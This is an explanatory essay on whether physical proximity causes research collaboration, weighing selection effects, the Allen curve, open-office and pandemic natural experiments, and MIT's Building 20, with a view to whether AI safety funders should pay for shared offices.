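# Physical proximity and research collaboration, and what the evidence means for AI safety researchers

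## Why is it hard to tell whether proximity helps research?

Researchers who share a corridor talk and publish together more often than researchers on opposite sides of a country. University and foundation leaders often cite this as a reason to gather a field in one place. Funders and research groups have to decide whether to pay for that. The money for a shared building, or for moving people to one city, could instead pay researchers where they already live and fly them to meet a few times a year.

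Physical proximity is expensive. American high-tech inventors cluster in a few costly cities, and the top ten cities in computer science hold 70% of that field's inventors (Moretti, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*). Companies pay for proximity too. Microsoft moved 1,200 engineers and cut the travel time between their buildings by 46%, because it wanted them to talk face to face instead of by email and Skype (Catalini, 2018, *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*).

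AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, face the same choice. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for an office in Berkeley, California, that people from roughly 20 organisations shared, according to its grant notice *Constellation*. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still lists co-working spaces, alongside courses and conferences, in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Its average grant is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), so an office on that scale costs about as much as ten average grants.

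Such spending makes sense only if proximity itself causes people to collaborate more or do better work. That is much harder to show than that neighbours collaborate.

### What researchers can count

Most of the evidence comes from the science of science, which studies how research works by analysing the records it leaves. The field usually measures collaboration by coauthorship. Two people who sign the same paper have very probably worked together, and databases of papers go back decades and give each author's institution. But Catalini, who relies on this measure, points out that it covers only collaborations that end in a peer-reviewed publication. It misses joint projects that fail and conversations that save somebody six months of work.

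Economists use citations to trace how knowledge travels, since an author who cites a paper presumably knew of it, and they use the number of citations a paper receives as a rough measure of its quality. They use patents in much the same way to study inventions. Moretti relates the number of patents an inventor produces in a year to the size of the local cluster, and other economists have followed inventors who changed city to see whether their old neighbours kept citing them. In *Proximity*, the economist Matt Clancy, who reviews this literature in a newsletter, warns against relying too heavily on patent citations, calling them "a pretty imperfect measure". Finally, some studies count messages and conversations, using email logs or questionnaires that ask people whom they spoke to. These counts come closest to measuring everyday contact between colleagues, but they don't show whether that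 contact led to a discovery.

All these counts miss some of the effects proximity might have. One is the spread of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to keep an unreliable instrument working or when to distrust a result that looks too clean. People usually pick it up by working alongside someone who has it, and they don't cite that person for teaching them. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of collaboration in AI research, cites earlier work by the economists Alain Rallet and André Torre, who argued that passing on tacit knowledge requires frequent face-to-face contact.

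A peer effect is a change in a researcher's output or choices caused by the colleagues around them. The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's at MIT. In a remark that Catalini quotes, Solow later attributed the change in his interests to where he sat and to how well the two men got on. A university can assign adjacent offices, but it can't make the people in them like each other. When office neighbors are also friends, the effect of proximity is hard to separate from the effect of friendship.

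### Room, building, campus, city

"Colocation" can mean working at neighbouring desks or in the same building, campus or city, so the word is of little use unless we know which is meant. People at neighbouring desks overhear each other. People in the same building meet mostly by accident, at the lift or the coffee machine. People on the same campus are a short walk apart, but someone has to decide to make the trip. People in the same city usually need an appointment to meet.

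Studies set the cutoff for colocation at different points along this range, often because of what their records allow. Catalini, who studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris, counted two labs as colocated when they occupied the same tower or the same connecting building. Records of which floor a lab was on were often missing, but where they existed, the estimated effects were roughly twice as large for labs that also shared a floor. Even the labs he calls distant were fairly close, at 170 metres apart on average and less than half a kilometre at most, and Clancy observes that collaborating across a campus is probably still pretty easy.

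The main study of whether remote teams produce fewer disruptive papers counts a team as onsite if all its members work in one city, and as remote if they work in two or more. Two coauthors who work at opposite ends of London and never meet would therefore count as onsite, while a pair who meet every week by taking the train between Oxford and London would count as remote.

People who argue for or against shared offices often use a result from one scale of distance to support a decision at another, such as citing a finding about neighbouring desks as a reason to move to San Francisco. The outcome measured also tends to differ between scales. Campus studies mostly count joint papers, while much of the work on cities counts patents, so a reader who applies a campus result to a city may be changing both the distance and the outcome.

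Proximity also varies in duration. Temporary colocation means being in the same place for hours to months, as at a conference, on a visit or during a residency. It costs far less than working on the same corridor for years, and its effects may be very different.

### Neighbours who chose each other

The evidence is hard to interpret mainly because people who already want to work together choose to be near each other. This selection effect makes proximity look more effective than it is.

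Researchers who already want to work together may ask for adjacent offices, so neighbours can collaborate more often even if proximity has no effect. In a hypothetical department with 200 possible pairs of researchers, 20 pairs have adjacent offices. Ten pairs want to write a paper together and will do so wherever they sit. All ten ask for adjacent offices, and six get them. At the end of the year, six of the 20 neighbouring pairs have published together (30%), compared with four of the other 180 (about 2%). Neighbours are 13.5 times as likely to collaborate, but proximity caused none of the difference. If the dean had assigned offices by lottery, on average one of the ten pairs would have been neighbours and nine would not, so the expected rate would be 5% in both groups.

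Administrators also select who works near whom. They put chemists near chemists, and they arrange space according to their beliefs about which teams will gain most from being close. Geographical neighbours therefore tend to be near each other in other ways. *Proximity Matters* follows a line of work that separates physical proximity from cognitive proximity (knowing similar things), social proximity (knowing each other), organisational proximity (having the same employer) and institutional proximity (working under similar rules). If a study measures only physical distance, its estimate of the effect of physical proximity will include some of the effects of the other kinds.

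Moving to a new job raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. An ambitious researcher who moves to a famous centre and then publishes more might have published more anywhere. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) follows professors who change university. The share of new collaborators among the people they publish with rises after a move and peaks about three years later, at an estimated 0.018. But it was already slightly raised, by 0.011, four years before the move. Gaining new collaborators may help to bring about the move, and anyone who looked only at the years afterwards would attribute the whole increase to the new location.

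At Jussieu, the link between proximity and collaboration was much weaker when labs had little choice over where they were located. Asbestos removal forced the labs there to move repeatedly from 1997 onwards, often at short notice. Before the moves began, pairs of labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as pairs in different buildings. During the moves, they were 1.14 times as likely, a difference that was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it.

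Catalini's main analysis, which follows the same pairs of labs through their moves, finds that sharing a building increased collaboration, so selection does not explain the entire premium. The premium may have fallen partly because labs that have just become neighbours need time to start a project and publish it. Labs that have just lost a neighbour may also keep working with it from across the campus, which raises the count for distant pairs. Catalini takes the fall as a sign that the new layout was worse than the one the labs would have chosen. The two figures do show that a simple comparison of neighbours with non-neighbours, the kind of number most often used to argue for shared offices, depends heavily on who decided where people sat.

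### Ways around selection

The cleanest way to separate the effect of proximity from people's existing reasons to collaborate is to assign proximity at random. In an experiment that Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published in 2017, chance decided which scientists at one university shared a room for a 90-minute session of exchanging information. Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Because the assignment was random, they had no more reason to collaborate beforehand than pairs in different rooms, so the difference can only come from the session or from luck. But the effect of a 90-minute session on grant applications is a much narrower question than the effect of five years in the same building on research findings. An experiment on that scale would be hard to run, because few researchers would let chance decide which city they live in.

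For longer periods and greater distances, economists look for natural experiments, events outside the researchers' control that change who is near whom. The Jussieu moves are one example, because they were forced by asbestos work that had nothing to do with anybody's research agenda. Catalini contrasts them with a campus expansion, which also gives labs new neighbours. In an expansion, labs have more influence over who gets the new space, and the university may be building because its research is going well. The order of the Jussieu moves was still not random, since labs in mathematics and computer science were easy to move and went before those with heavy instruments. Catalini concedes that forced moves of this kind "do not constitute random assignment".

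The third approach compares before with after and adds a control group. Looking at the same people before and after they become neighbours removes whatever is permanent about them, such as an old friendship or a shared discipline. It does not remove changes that would have happened anyway, so the analyst subtracts the change among similar people who did not move closer. Suppose that pairs of labs that become neighbours go from 4 joint papers a year per thousand pairs to 12, while pairs that stay apart go from 4 to 6. The first group rose by 8, but 2 of that was a general rise, which leaves 6 as the estimated effect of proximity. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Catalini writes it as a regression:

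Y(i,j,t) = γ(i,j) + δ(t) + β × After(i,j,t) + ε(i,j,t)

Here Y is 1 if labs i and j publish together in year t and 0 otherwise. The term γ stands for everything about the pair that stays the same over time, and δ for whatever affected the whole campus that year. After switches from 0 to 1 when the moves put the two labs in the same building. The effect we want to estimate, that of sharing a building, is β, and ε is everything else.

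The method fails if something besides distance changed for the same pairs at the same time. If two labs were planning a project and arranged to move next to each other, β would include the project's effect on their collaboration. Looking at the years before the move is a partial check, because labs that arranged to sit beside a favoured partner should already have been working with it more and more. A flat trend before the move is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a plan that had not yet led to a paper.

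Klebel and Traag write in *Introduction to causality in science studies* that many publications in the field lack methods that could support their causal claims, and that mistaking a prediction for a cause can make policy ineffective or even harmful. For example, a seating plan may predict very well who will write papers together, which is enough for a journal editor looking for conflicts of interest. But a funder deciding whether to lease an office needs to know what would happen if the seating plan were different.

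### Finding a collaborator and working with one

If proximity does cause collaboration, it could do so at two stages, which Catalini separates by their costs. Search cost is the time and effort needed to find a collaborator or learn what another researcher is working on. Execution cost is the time and effort needed to carry out a joint project, including meetings, coordination, monitoring progress and explaining complicated things. A shared building lowers both, because people run into colleagues they would never have looked up and can settle in two minutes at a whiteboard what would otherwise take a long exchange of emails.

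Becoming neighbours makes it easier for two labs both to find each other and to work together, so both explanations predict more joint work, and we can't tell from an increase which one is right. We can learn more from what happens when the labs are separated again. If search was the main barrier, they should keep collaborating by phone and occasional visits, because they already know each other. If execution was the main barrier, collaboration should drop, because working together becomes harder again as soon as one lab moves out.

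The explanations also differ on who benefits. If proximity makes collaborators easier to find, it should matter most to labs that would otherwise never have heard of each other, and very little to labs whose members read the same journals and attend the same conferences. If it makes joint work easier to carry out, it should help people who already work together at least as much as strangers.

If the barrier is finding collaborators, a few months in the same place might start collaborations that last for years after everyone has gone home, which would make temporary colocation good value for a funder. If the barrier is working together once a project has started, the benefit lasts only while people share a space, so the funder would have to keep paying for it.

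It is also hard to measure the effect of proximity by studying neighbours whom a move separates. They are seldom a random sample, because universities seat people by discipline, and they often keep meeting at seminars and conferences after the move. Longer moves also change more than proximity. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) compares scholars who moved abroad once with similar scholars who stayed. Before the move, both groups collaborated in much the same way, mainly within their own country. Afterwards, the migrants' collaboration with that country fell sharply and then settled at a lower level, while the pattern of those who stayed hardly changed. This seems to fit the idea that distance makes joint projects harder to carry out. But unlike a lab that moves across a campus, a scholar who emigrates usually also changes employer, and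 often funders and students. Any of these changes could end a joint project even if distance had no effect.

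## How fast does communication fall with distance?

The best-known measurements of everyday contact between colleagues come from Thomas Allen, a professor of management at MIT. He studied how technical information moves through research and development laboratories, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, and published the results in a 1977 book, *Managing the Flow of Technology*. The book's chart of communication against distance is now called the Allen curve. Allen mainly wanted to know why some laboratories turn information into good technical work and others don't. The finding about distance was a by-product, according to *What Is the Allen Curve?*, an explainer from the workplace-software company Happily.ai.

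### What Allen asked and what he plotted

Allen asked engineers and scientists whom they communicated with to get their work done (Morelli, Eppinger and Gulati, 1995, *Predicting Technical Communication in Product Development Organizations*). One of his early questionnaires appears in *The Problem of Internal Consulting in Research and Development Organizations* (Allen, Gerstenfeld and Gerstberger, 1968). It listed the respondent's main colleagues, with a row of numbers beside each name. Once a week, the respondent circled the number of times they had communicated with each colleague about work, whether in conversation, by memo or at a seminar. Allen listed colleagues separately because he doubted that people could give a reliable total from memory. After a few weeks, many respondents began to keep their own tallies.

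For the curve, Allen took pairs of people and compared the distance between their desks with whether they communicated about technical matters at least once in a week. For example, if 200 pairs sit 10 metres apart and 20 of them communicate in a given week, the probability of weekly communication at 10 metres is 20/200, or 10%.

The resulting curve falls steeply over the first few metres and then flattens. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *We Shape Our Buildings*, which reproduce the chart, the vertical scale stops at 25%, so even the closest pairs had at most about a one-in-four chance of a technical exchange in a given week. *What Is the Allen Curve?* reports that a reader who worked from the 1977 book put the probability at about 5% at 50 metres and found that the curve came close to its lowest level within 25 to 30 metres. According to Morelli and colleagues, two people 30 metres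 apart are nearly as unlikely to communicate as two people 250 kilometres apart.

Allen later described the decline as an inverse-square law. In *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* (2008), Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman write that the probability of regular communication falls with the square of the distance, so that doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. This can't be true of the whole curve. If the probability is 10% at 10 metres, a pure inverse-square law gives 250% at 2 metres, which is impossible, and 0.6% at 40 metres, which is far below the floor. It works better as a description of the steep part, with the floor added on:

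p(d) = 0.05 + 5/d²

Here p is the probability of communicating in a given week and d is the distance in metres. The formula is an illustration that roughly matches the readings above. Allen did not fit it to his data, and it does not hold for desks closer than about 2.5 metres. It gives 25% at 5 metres, 10% at 10 metres and 6% at 20 metres.

Suppose a colleague moves from a desk 10 metres away to one 40 metres away. Under the formula, the weekly probability of communicating falls from 10% to 5.3%. Over a working year of 48 weeks, the pair would go from communicating in about five weeks to two or three. If the colleague then moved to another city, the formula predicts almost no further drop. But if the colleague had moved from 10 metres to 5, the pair would have communicated in 12 of the 48 weeks. On these figures, moving someone a few metres within a room can affect communication more than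 moving them between cities.

The "distant" labs in Catalini's study of the Jussieu campus were 170 metres apart on average, well into the flat part of Allen's curve. If the curve held at Jussieu, moving two of those labs from 170 metres apart to 60 would barely increase everyday conversation between them.

### Is there a threshold?

Popular accounts usually reduce the curve to a single cutoff but disagree about where it is. Machine Design's *The Changing Nature of Collocation* puts it at 10 metres. Ribbonfarm's *The Fifty-Foot Rule Reconsidered* (2007) discusses a "law" that most collaborations happen between people less than fifty feet (about 15 metres) apart, and credits it to Allen's book, which the author admits not having read. The consultancy Anecdote looked for a source and found a passage by Sara Kiesler and Jonathon Cummings that puts the drop at about 30 metres. Wikipedia and the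 publisher of a later book by Allen say 50 metres.

The curve is smooth, so each of these cutoffs is a choice. Most of the steep fall happens within the first 10 metres. The curve levels off at roughly 30 metres, the figure that academic papers citing Allen tend to use. Fifty metres is the least useful cutoff, because a planner who treats it as the limit will seat people 45 metres apart and expect them to talk.

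Another popular claim is that people are four times as likely to communicate regularly with someone 2 metres away as with someone 20 metres away. Rita McGrath, who writes on business strategy, repeats it from an unnamed observer. *What Is the Allen Curve?* couldn't trace a very similar claim, about 6 and 60 feet, to anything Allen published. The ratio roughly matches the chart, where 25% is about four times 6%, but it should not be quoted as Allen's finding.

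Another problem with the fifty-foot rule is that Allen's curve gives the probability that a particular pair will communicate, not the share of all communication that happens between neighbours, which also depends on how many people sit at each distance. Suppose an engineer has 10 colleagues nearby, each with a 15% chance of talking to her in a given week, and 60 further away, each with a 5% chance. On average, she will talk to 1.5 nearby colleagues and 3 distant ones that week. Most of her contacts are with people who sit far away, even though each nearby colleague is three times as likely to talk to her.

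### Departments, group size and floors

People in the same department communicate more than people in different departments at the same distance. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides show the two groups as separate curves over the first 60 metres. Machine Design puts the chance of a meaningful interaction between people more than 10 metres apart at 5% if they have no common task and 15% if they do. If these figures are right, sharing a task increases communication at a distance as much as being several metres closer.

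The advantage of a shared department shrinks as the department grows. The slides give the gap between the two curves as a function of 1/N, where N is the size of the group, and show a power curve fitted to the probability of communication in departments of up to 50 people. This is plausible because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people, from 45 in a department of 10 to 1,225 in a department of 50, and people don't have time to keep up with 49 colleagues every week.

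Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman conclude that people with no technical matter to discuss won't communicate often, even over very short distances. Engineers may also hold back when they do have a reason to talk. In a second part of the 1968 study, 19 engineers recorded where they looked for information in 111 searches. They turned first to a colleague in their own laboratory 31 times, fewer than the roughly 42 predicted from their overall use of colleagues. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the psychological burden of asking for help and to employers who did too little to reward it. Sitting closer to colleagues does not remove either obstacle.

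People on different floors communicate less than the distance between them would suggest. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Physical and Organizational Space* (2006), another set of lecture slides, says that "vertical separation is disastrous for communication" and attributes this to people coming to think of their own floor as the whole building. The weekly probability of communication between people on different floors was 1% at a computer company with up to six floors and 4% at an agricultural research institute with up to three. It was 14% in a three-storey building at Corning Glass Works, where an atrium let people see colleagues on other floors. The slides recommend atriums on this basis, but three buildings with different employers and different kinds of work are weak evidence for the effect of one architectural feature. They do show that the popular claim that colleagues on separate floors almost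 never communicate is too strong.

### Telephone and email

Allen found that pairs who met in person more often also phoned and emailed each other more often, so calls and emails did not make up for distance. The explanation in the 2006 slides is that complex problems are hard to discuss remotely, so engineers phone or email to arrange a meeting and then talk in person.

Twenty years earlier, Allen (1986), in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, distinguished two reasons engineers communicate. One is to coordinate their tasks, and Allen expected computers to help with that because project status and design changes are easy to write down. The other is to keep up with their technical specialty, and he thought they would still depend on conversation for that. But he thought print might be good enough for basic research scientists. Many readers who apply the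 Allen curve to academic research overlook this difference between scientists and engineers.

Later work found that communication also falls with distance online. Lekse and Recker (2014) studied an internal microblogging network that linked 897 Australian supermarkets. *What Is the Allen Curve?* reports that people on the network interacted less with colleagues who were further away, even though anyone could read and join any conversation.

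None of this proves that meeting in person causes people to email each other. Engineers who share a project have more reason to meet, phone and write than engineers with nothing in common, so the correlation would appear even if each channel had no effect on the others. To find out whether email replaces conversation, researchers need a case where something reduces face-to-face contact without changing the work.

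### What happens when the walls come down

*The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) reports two such cases. Two large companies moved headquarters staff from cubicles to open-plan floors, partly to encourage conversation. At the first company, 52 employees wore badges that detected when two wearers faced each other within 10 metres and took turns speaking. The badges recorded 15 working days before the move and another 15 about three months later. Face-to-face time fell by 72%, from about 5.8 hours per person per day to 1.7. The employees sent each other 56% more emails and 67% more instant messages. Executives told the researchers that the company's internal measures of productivity had also declined.

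The result was similar at the second company, where the researchers followed 100 employees for eight weeks before and eight weeks after the redesign. The employees' face-to-face time fell by about 70%, while email between them rose by 22% to 50%, depending on the statistical model. Such a large drop at both companies is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither study had a comparison group that stayed in cubicles, so something else that changed in those months may account for part of it.

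At the second company, the redesign removed the partitions but left adjacent seats about 2 metres apart, as they had been before, so the result does not contradict Allen. It shows that people can respond to a loss of privacy by withdrawing, and that an office planner can't use the Allen curve to predict the effect of an open floor.

Pairs who talk more in person also tend to email each other more, as Allen found. But when a change to the building reduced face-to-face contact for everyone, email increased. These findings are compatible because pairs with more to discuss use every channel more, and any pair that stops talking in person may move some of its discussion online.

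Bernstein and Turban also measured the walking distance between desks at the second company. Each extra metre was associated with 0.07 fewer minutes of conversation per pair over the eight weeks, or about two minutes less for every 30 metres. Pairs on the same team talked for 41 minutes more. When the same pairs were compared before and after the move, changes in distance had no detectable effect.

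This is weaker evidence against the Allen curve than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Bernstein and Turban analysed only the 1,830 pairs who interacted during the study, out of 4,950 possible pairs among 100 people. Allen counted every pair and asked whether they communicated at all. Distance could easily stop two people from ever talking but have little effect on how long they talk once they start. Bernstein and Turban's study also covered only one floor, so it left out longer distances and stairs. Still, given the gap between 41 minutes and two, a manager who wants two people to talk should probably consider giving them a joint task before moving their desks.

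### Do researchers follow the same pattern?

Allen studied engineers in industrial laboratories, whose problems called for frequent exchanges with colleagues. Kraut, Egido and Galegher (1988), in *Patterns of Contact and Communication in Scientific Research Collaboration*, studied joint research projects among scientists. They proposed that proximity leads to frequent contact, which leads to conversations about work, some of which turn into projects. In a later chapter, *Understanding effects of proximity on collaboration*, Kraut, Fussell and colleagues (2002) added that proximity makes people aware of what others are doing. A researcher can see when a colleague is at her desk and not busy, and so when to ask a question, but she can't tell this from email.

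If collaborations begin with chance encounters, the routes people take should matter as well as the distance between their desks. Kabo and colleagues (2014) tested this in two academic buildings by measuring path overlap, the extent to which two people's usual walking routes coincide. Two people at opposite ends of a corridor who use the same coffee machine may meet more often than neighbours who leave their offices in opposite directions. *What Is the Allen Curve?* reports that researchers with more path overlap were more likely to start new collaborations and to win funding for joint grant applications.

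An MIT team found something similar on a larger scale. The team used email records from February 2020, which MIT Campus Planning describes as anonymised counts of exchanges between departments, labs and other research units. It also modelled the routes that 1,455 office occupants in 33 units probably walked to work. Units near the same dining facilities emailed each other more, other things being equal, according to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Building bridges, not silos*. MIT News reports that joint papers are also more common between researchers who work closer together on the MIT campus.

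These findings extend Allen's result to academic researchers, though selection may explain part of them.

### When the offices closed

The pandemic closed offices and laboratories in March 2020, which let researchers study communication when almost nobody shared a building. Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed the communications of 61,182 Microsoft employees. *What Is the Allen Curve?* reports that the time these employees spent collaborating across groups fell by about 25%, and that their networks became more static and more closed off from one another. But the employees had worked on several campuses, so the study could not easily connect the changes to the distance between particular people.

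Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) could make that connection in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* because they knew where people's offices were. They studied the email of 2,834 MIT faculty and postdocs over 18 months. MIT halted in-person research on 23 March 2020.

They focused on weak ties, an idea the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1973. Close colleagues tend to know the same people and hear the same news. A weak tie links people in different parts of a network, so it can carry information that neither would get from their usual circle. Carmody and colleagues counted a link as a weak tie if the two people emailed each other but had no other contact in common. For example, a chemist and an economist who email each other would not have a weak tie if both also emailed the same statistician. The results were very similar when the team defined weak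 ties by infrequent contact instead.

The number of links within and between research units did not change significantly when the campus closed, but the number of weak ties dropped by 6.2%, and the number of new weak ties appearing each weekday dropped by 38.7%. People kept most of the contacts they had and made fewer new ones. The team estimated a cumulative loss of about 5,100 weak ties by July 2021, or 1.8 per person. The cumulative loss of new weak ties was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a sudden drop is stronger than the evidence for the cumulative loss.

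The team used weekend email to estimate what would have happened without the closure, reasoning that most researchers were not in the office at weekends anyway. This accounts for holidays and the academic calendar, but not for anything else that changed on weekdays in March 2020, including halted experiments, cancelled seminars and children at home.

The number of new weak ties fell clearly between people in different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other, but the declines at longer distances were not statistically significant. General disruption should have affected distant pairs too. A loss of chance encounters fits the pattern much better, because people whose offices are half a kilometre apart rarely ran into each other before the closure. The 150-metre band is much wider than the steep part of Allen's curve, but it includes people who worked next door to each other,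 so the two results are compatible.

New weak ties in the email network increased within the same lab. Carmody and colleagues suggest that labmates began to email the small questions they used to ask in person. Bernstein and Turban saw the same substitution, which means email records can show growing contact between people who are talking less.

MIT reopened in September 2021, with many labs limiting people to three days a week on campus. Nearby researchers accounted for a larger share of new weak ties than the team had forecast, but the total number of new weak ties did not rise above the forecast. The team's simulation, which switched proximity off in March 2020 and on again in September 2021, predicted a complete recovery if everyone returned full time. In that simulation, proximity multiplies the effect of what two people already have in common, so putting two people with nothing in common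 side by side creates no tie. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman had found something similar with engineers who had no reason to talk.

### Cause, and the value of the talk

The MIT closure was a natural experiment, so it gives better evidence of cause than the Allen curve does. Allen observed laboratories as he found them, and part of the steep fall in his chart probably reflects selection, since people who already work together usually sit together. Drawing separate curves for people inside and outside a department removes only some of this selection, because teams within a department usually sit together too.

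A project's tasks can predict much of who will talk to whom. Morelli and colleagues followed a project to develop an electrical connector, with about 30 active members at five locations. They asked the team what information each task would need and from whom, then measured communication with weekly questionnaires. The team's initial answers predicted 81% of the links that people used to coordinate their work, but also many links that never appeared, so they were better at identifying who might need to talk than who would. If tasks predict communication this well, and managers seat people by task, distance will seem to explain communication even where it has little effect of its own.

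The curve also doesn't measure whether the communication was useful. A complaint about a broken printer would count as technical communication, and so would a conversation that saved a project. Allen examined usefulness separately in the 1968 study, in which pairs of laboratories worked on the same eight technical problems and government experts judged which solution to each was better. The better performers had consulted an average of 2.5 colleagues outside both their project and their specialty, compared with 0.125 for the weaker ones. The number of colleagues they consulted within the project made no difference. The sample is small, and able engineers may simply know more people. If the result holds, though, the most valuable conversations were with the colleagues who sit furthest away in a typical seating plan.

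Allen argued that better internal communication was the most direct route to higher productivity in research and development, citing several studies in which the two were correlated. According to Morelli and colleagues, a 1980 study by Allen, Denis Lee and Michael Tushman found that good internal communication helped product and process development projects more than it helped research projects. Later studies have looked more closely at what colleagues give each other, such as the feedback software engineers write on each other's code.

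## What does MIT's Building 20 show?

People who argue for putting researchers in one building often cite Building 20, a shabby wooden structure that stood on the MIT campus from 1943 to 1998. Modern linguistics, an early atomic clock and Bose loudspeakers have roots there. In the popular account, people from different fields worked near each other in the building, and their chance conversations led to discoveries.

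### A temporary building that lasted 55 years

MIT needed Building 20 for the Radiation Laboratory, a wartime project to develop microwave radar. *Building 20*, Garfinkel's 1991 history in *Technology Review*, reports that an architect produced preliminary plans for 200,000 square feet in less than a day. The city did not allow wooden buildings in that neighbourhood, so MIT got its permit only by promising to tear this one down once it was no longer needed.

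The Radiation Laboratory closed after the war, but MIT kept the building because it was short of space. The first main occupant was the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which brought together electronics, physics, nuclear science and acoustics. The laboratory began moving to better quarters in 1957, and groups that couldn't find space elsewhere replaced it. When the journalist Alex Beam visited three decades later, a piano repair workshop shared a floor with the nuclear scientists' machine shop, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a well-known antiwar activist, worked a few doors from the offices for training military officers (Beam, 1988, *A Building with Soul*).

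### Did the famous work start with a meeting?

Radar is Building 20's best-known achievement, but the Radiation Laboratory had started work in 1940, three years before the building opened. Quanta Magazine (2017) credits the building with nine eventual Nobel Prize winners. A veteran of the radar project gave the same number and said that more than a fifth of the country's physicists had worked there at one time. If so, the government had already gathered many of the country's physicists for the war effort, and the building merely housed them.

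Linguistics is a better test. Morris Halle, who taught German and Russian at MIT, was studying the acoustics of Russian at the electronics laboratory when he hired Carol Chomsky. He met her husband, Noam, through her, according to MIT News' *Institute Professor Emeritus Morris Halle, innovative and influential linguist, dies at 94*. The two men argued in their first conversation and soon became close friends. Halle told MIT News that when Chomsky needed a job in 1955, he suggested that his department head hire him. They later had adjoining offices in Building 20 and wrote *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), which set out the rules behind English pronunciation. They were already close friends by the time they had adjoining offices, though working next to each other may have made a long book easier to write.

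The physicist Rainer Weiss worked out the basic design of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, in Building 20 in about 1970. He had the idea in 1967 while teaching a course on general relativity. He then spent a summer in a small room in the building, where he went to be left alone. He chose the room because it was "far from the telephone and near real apparatus", as he told Quanta Magazine. But Weiss did owe something to a colleague in the building, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias. Weiss had dropped out of MIT as a student and taken a job there as a technician under Zacharias, who persuaded him to return to his studies, according to Physics Today's *Rainer Weiss* (2017).

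The story of Amar Bose's loudspeakers comes closer to a chance encounter. In 1956 Bose bought a hi-fi system that sounded terrible, and he spent the summer in the building's acoustics laboratory trying to find out why. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, who directed the electronics laboratory, noticed a wedge with 22 loudspeakers in Bose's office and asked what it had to do with Bose's official subject, statistical communications theory. The two were unrelated, but Wiesner let him carry on, and the secret project became official. The visit gave Bose permission to pursue an idea he already had. Garfinkel doesn't say whether the office was in Building 20, which the electronics laboratory had begun to leave two years earlier.

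James Worden, who later ran an electric-vehicle company, was a first-year student interested in solar cars when he met the photography pioneer Harold Edgerton. Edgerton offered him space in Building 20, according to MIT News' *Building 20 denizens say farewell to former home*. The meeting clearly mattered, but its benefit to Worden was the space.

None of these accounts describes two researchers from different fields who met by accident in the building and made a discovery together. This may still have happened without being recorded, since people forget how conversations started and histories rarely record a useful remark in a corridor.

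### What the occupants thought

Former occupants credited the building with getting people to talk to each other. Walter Morrow, an engineer, recalled that the laboratories were so cramped that people pinned their doors open, and anyone walking past could see what was going on inside. The linguist Zwicky, in his 2012 blog post *Building 20*, praises the low, horizontal layout for encouraging chance meetings. He regularly passed the office of the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin on his way in and sometimes stopped to chat. MIT's provost, Joel Moses, stressed the mixture of disciplines.

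But occupants put at least as much weight on space and freedom. Wiesner said that people had a little more room than they needed. This seems to conflict with Morrow's description of cramped laboratories, though they may have been thinking of different parts of the building. Because the building was temporary and made of wood, people could alter it easily. In 1952 Zacharias knocked out two floors to fit a three-storey atomic clock.

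Halle scoffed at attempts to romanticise the place. To him, it mattered most that the building was "undervalued space". Linguistics was a risky new field, and he thought it got far more room at MIT than any other university would have given it. That let him replace solitary work in the library with group discussion. The proximity that helped here was among linguists, in rooms they controlled.

If Building 20 was productive because people from different fields met by chance, a funder should put many groups in one building. If the reason was its cheap, adaptable space, several ordinary buildings in different cities might do just as well.

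In a 1979 survey, Building 20's occupants liked the space and informality but complained about dirt, temperature and, despite the building's reputation for bringing people together, isolation. One professor wrote of being "put in storage". Working close together could also be a nuisance. Edgerton's group fired bullets through apples to photograph them, and a research assistant recalled on an MIT Alumni Association page that the researchers upstairs dropped a desk on the floor to protest the noise.

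### How the story spread

MIT did much to create the legend. Its museum held an exhibition about the building in 1980, and Beam's article appeared in *The Boston Globe* in 1988. In 1998 about 250 people came to a farewell celebration called "The Magical Incubator". *MIT's Building 20*, from MIT News, announced the celebration and listed the laboratories that had worked in the building.

In January 2012 Jonah Lehrer brought the story to a much larger audience in a *New Yorker* article, "Groupthink". According to Zwicky's summary, Lehrer argued that brainstorming without criticism doesn't work and that physical proximity makes people more creative, then used Building 20 as an example. But the passage on linguistics that Zwicky quotes is about cheap real estate and removable walls, as Halle's account was two decades earlier.

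By then MIT had built the Stata Center on the site of Building 20. It opened in 2004, with open spaces meant to reproduce the effects of the old building, according to MIT News' *Proximity boosts collaboration on MIT campus*.

### One building, chosen because it succeeded

Suppose 100 university buildings each have a 5% chance of producing several famous discoveries in half a century, whatever their design. About five will. A journalist who visits one of the five and asks what made it special will hear about open doors and movable walls. Many of the other 95 may have had the same features, but journalists don't write about them.

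To learn whether Building 20 was special, we would need to compare it with another building, such as Building 24. This permanent structure nearby was also built for the Radiation Laboratory, and MIT still uses it for laboratories and offices. Nobody seems to have compared the work done in the two, and nobody kept a list of the Building 20 projects that failed.

Even a good comparison would have trouble isolating the effect of proximity. The electronics laboratory inherited some of the best people from the radar project and received $600,000 a year from the armed forces with almost no conditions. When Wiesner wanted to add a group studying the biology of the brain, he phoned the navy's contract officer, who asked whether the work involved electrons and approved it because it did. Talented people with generous funding and little supervision might have done well in any building.

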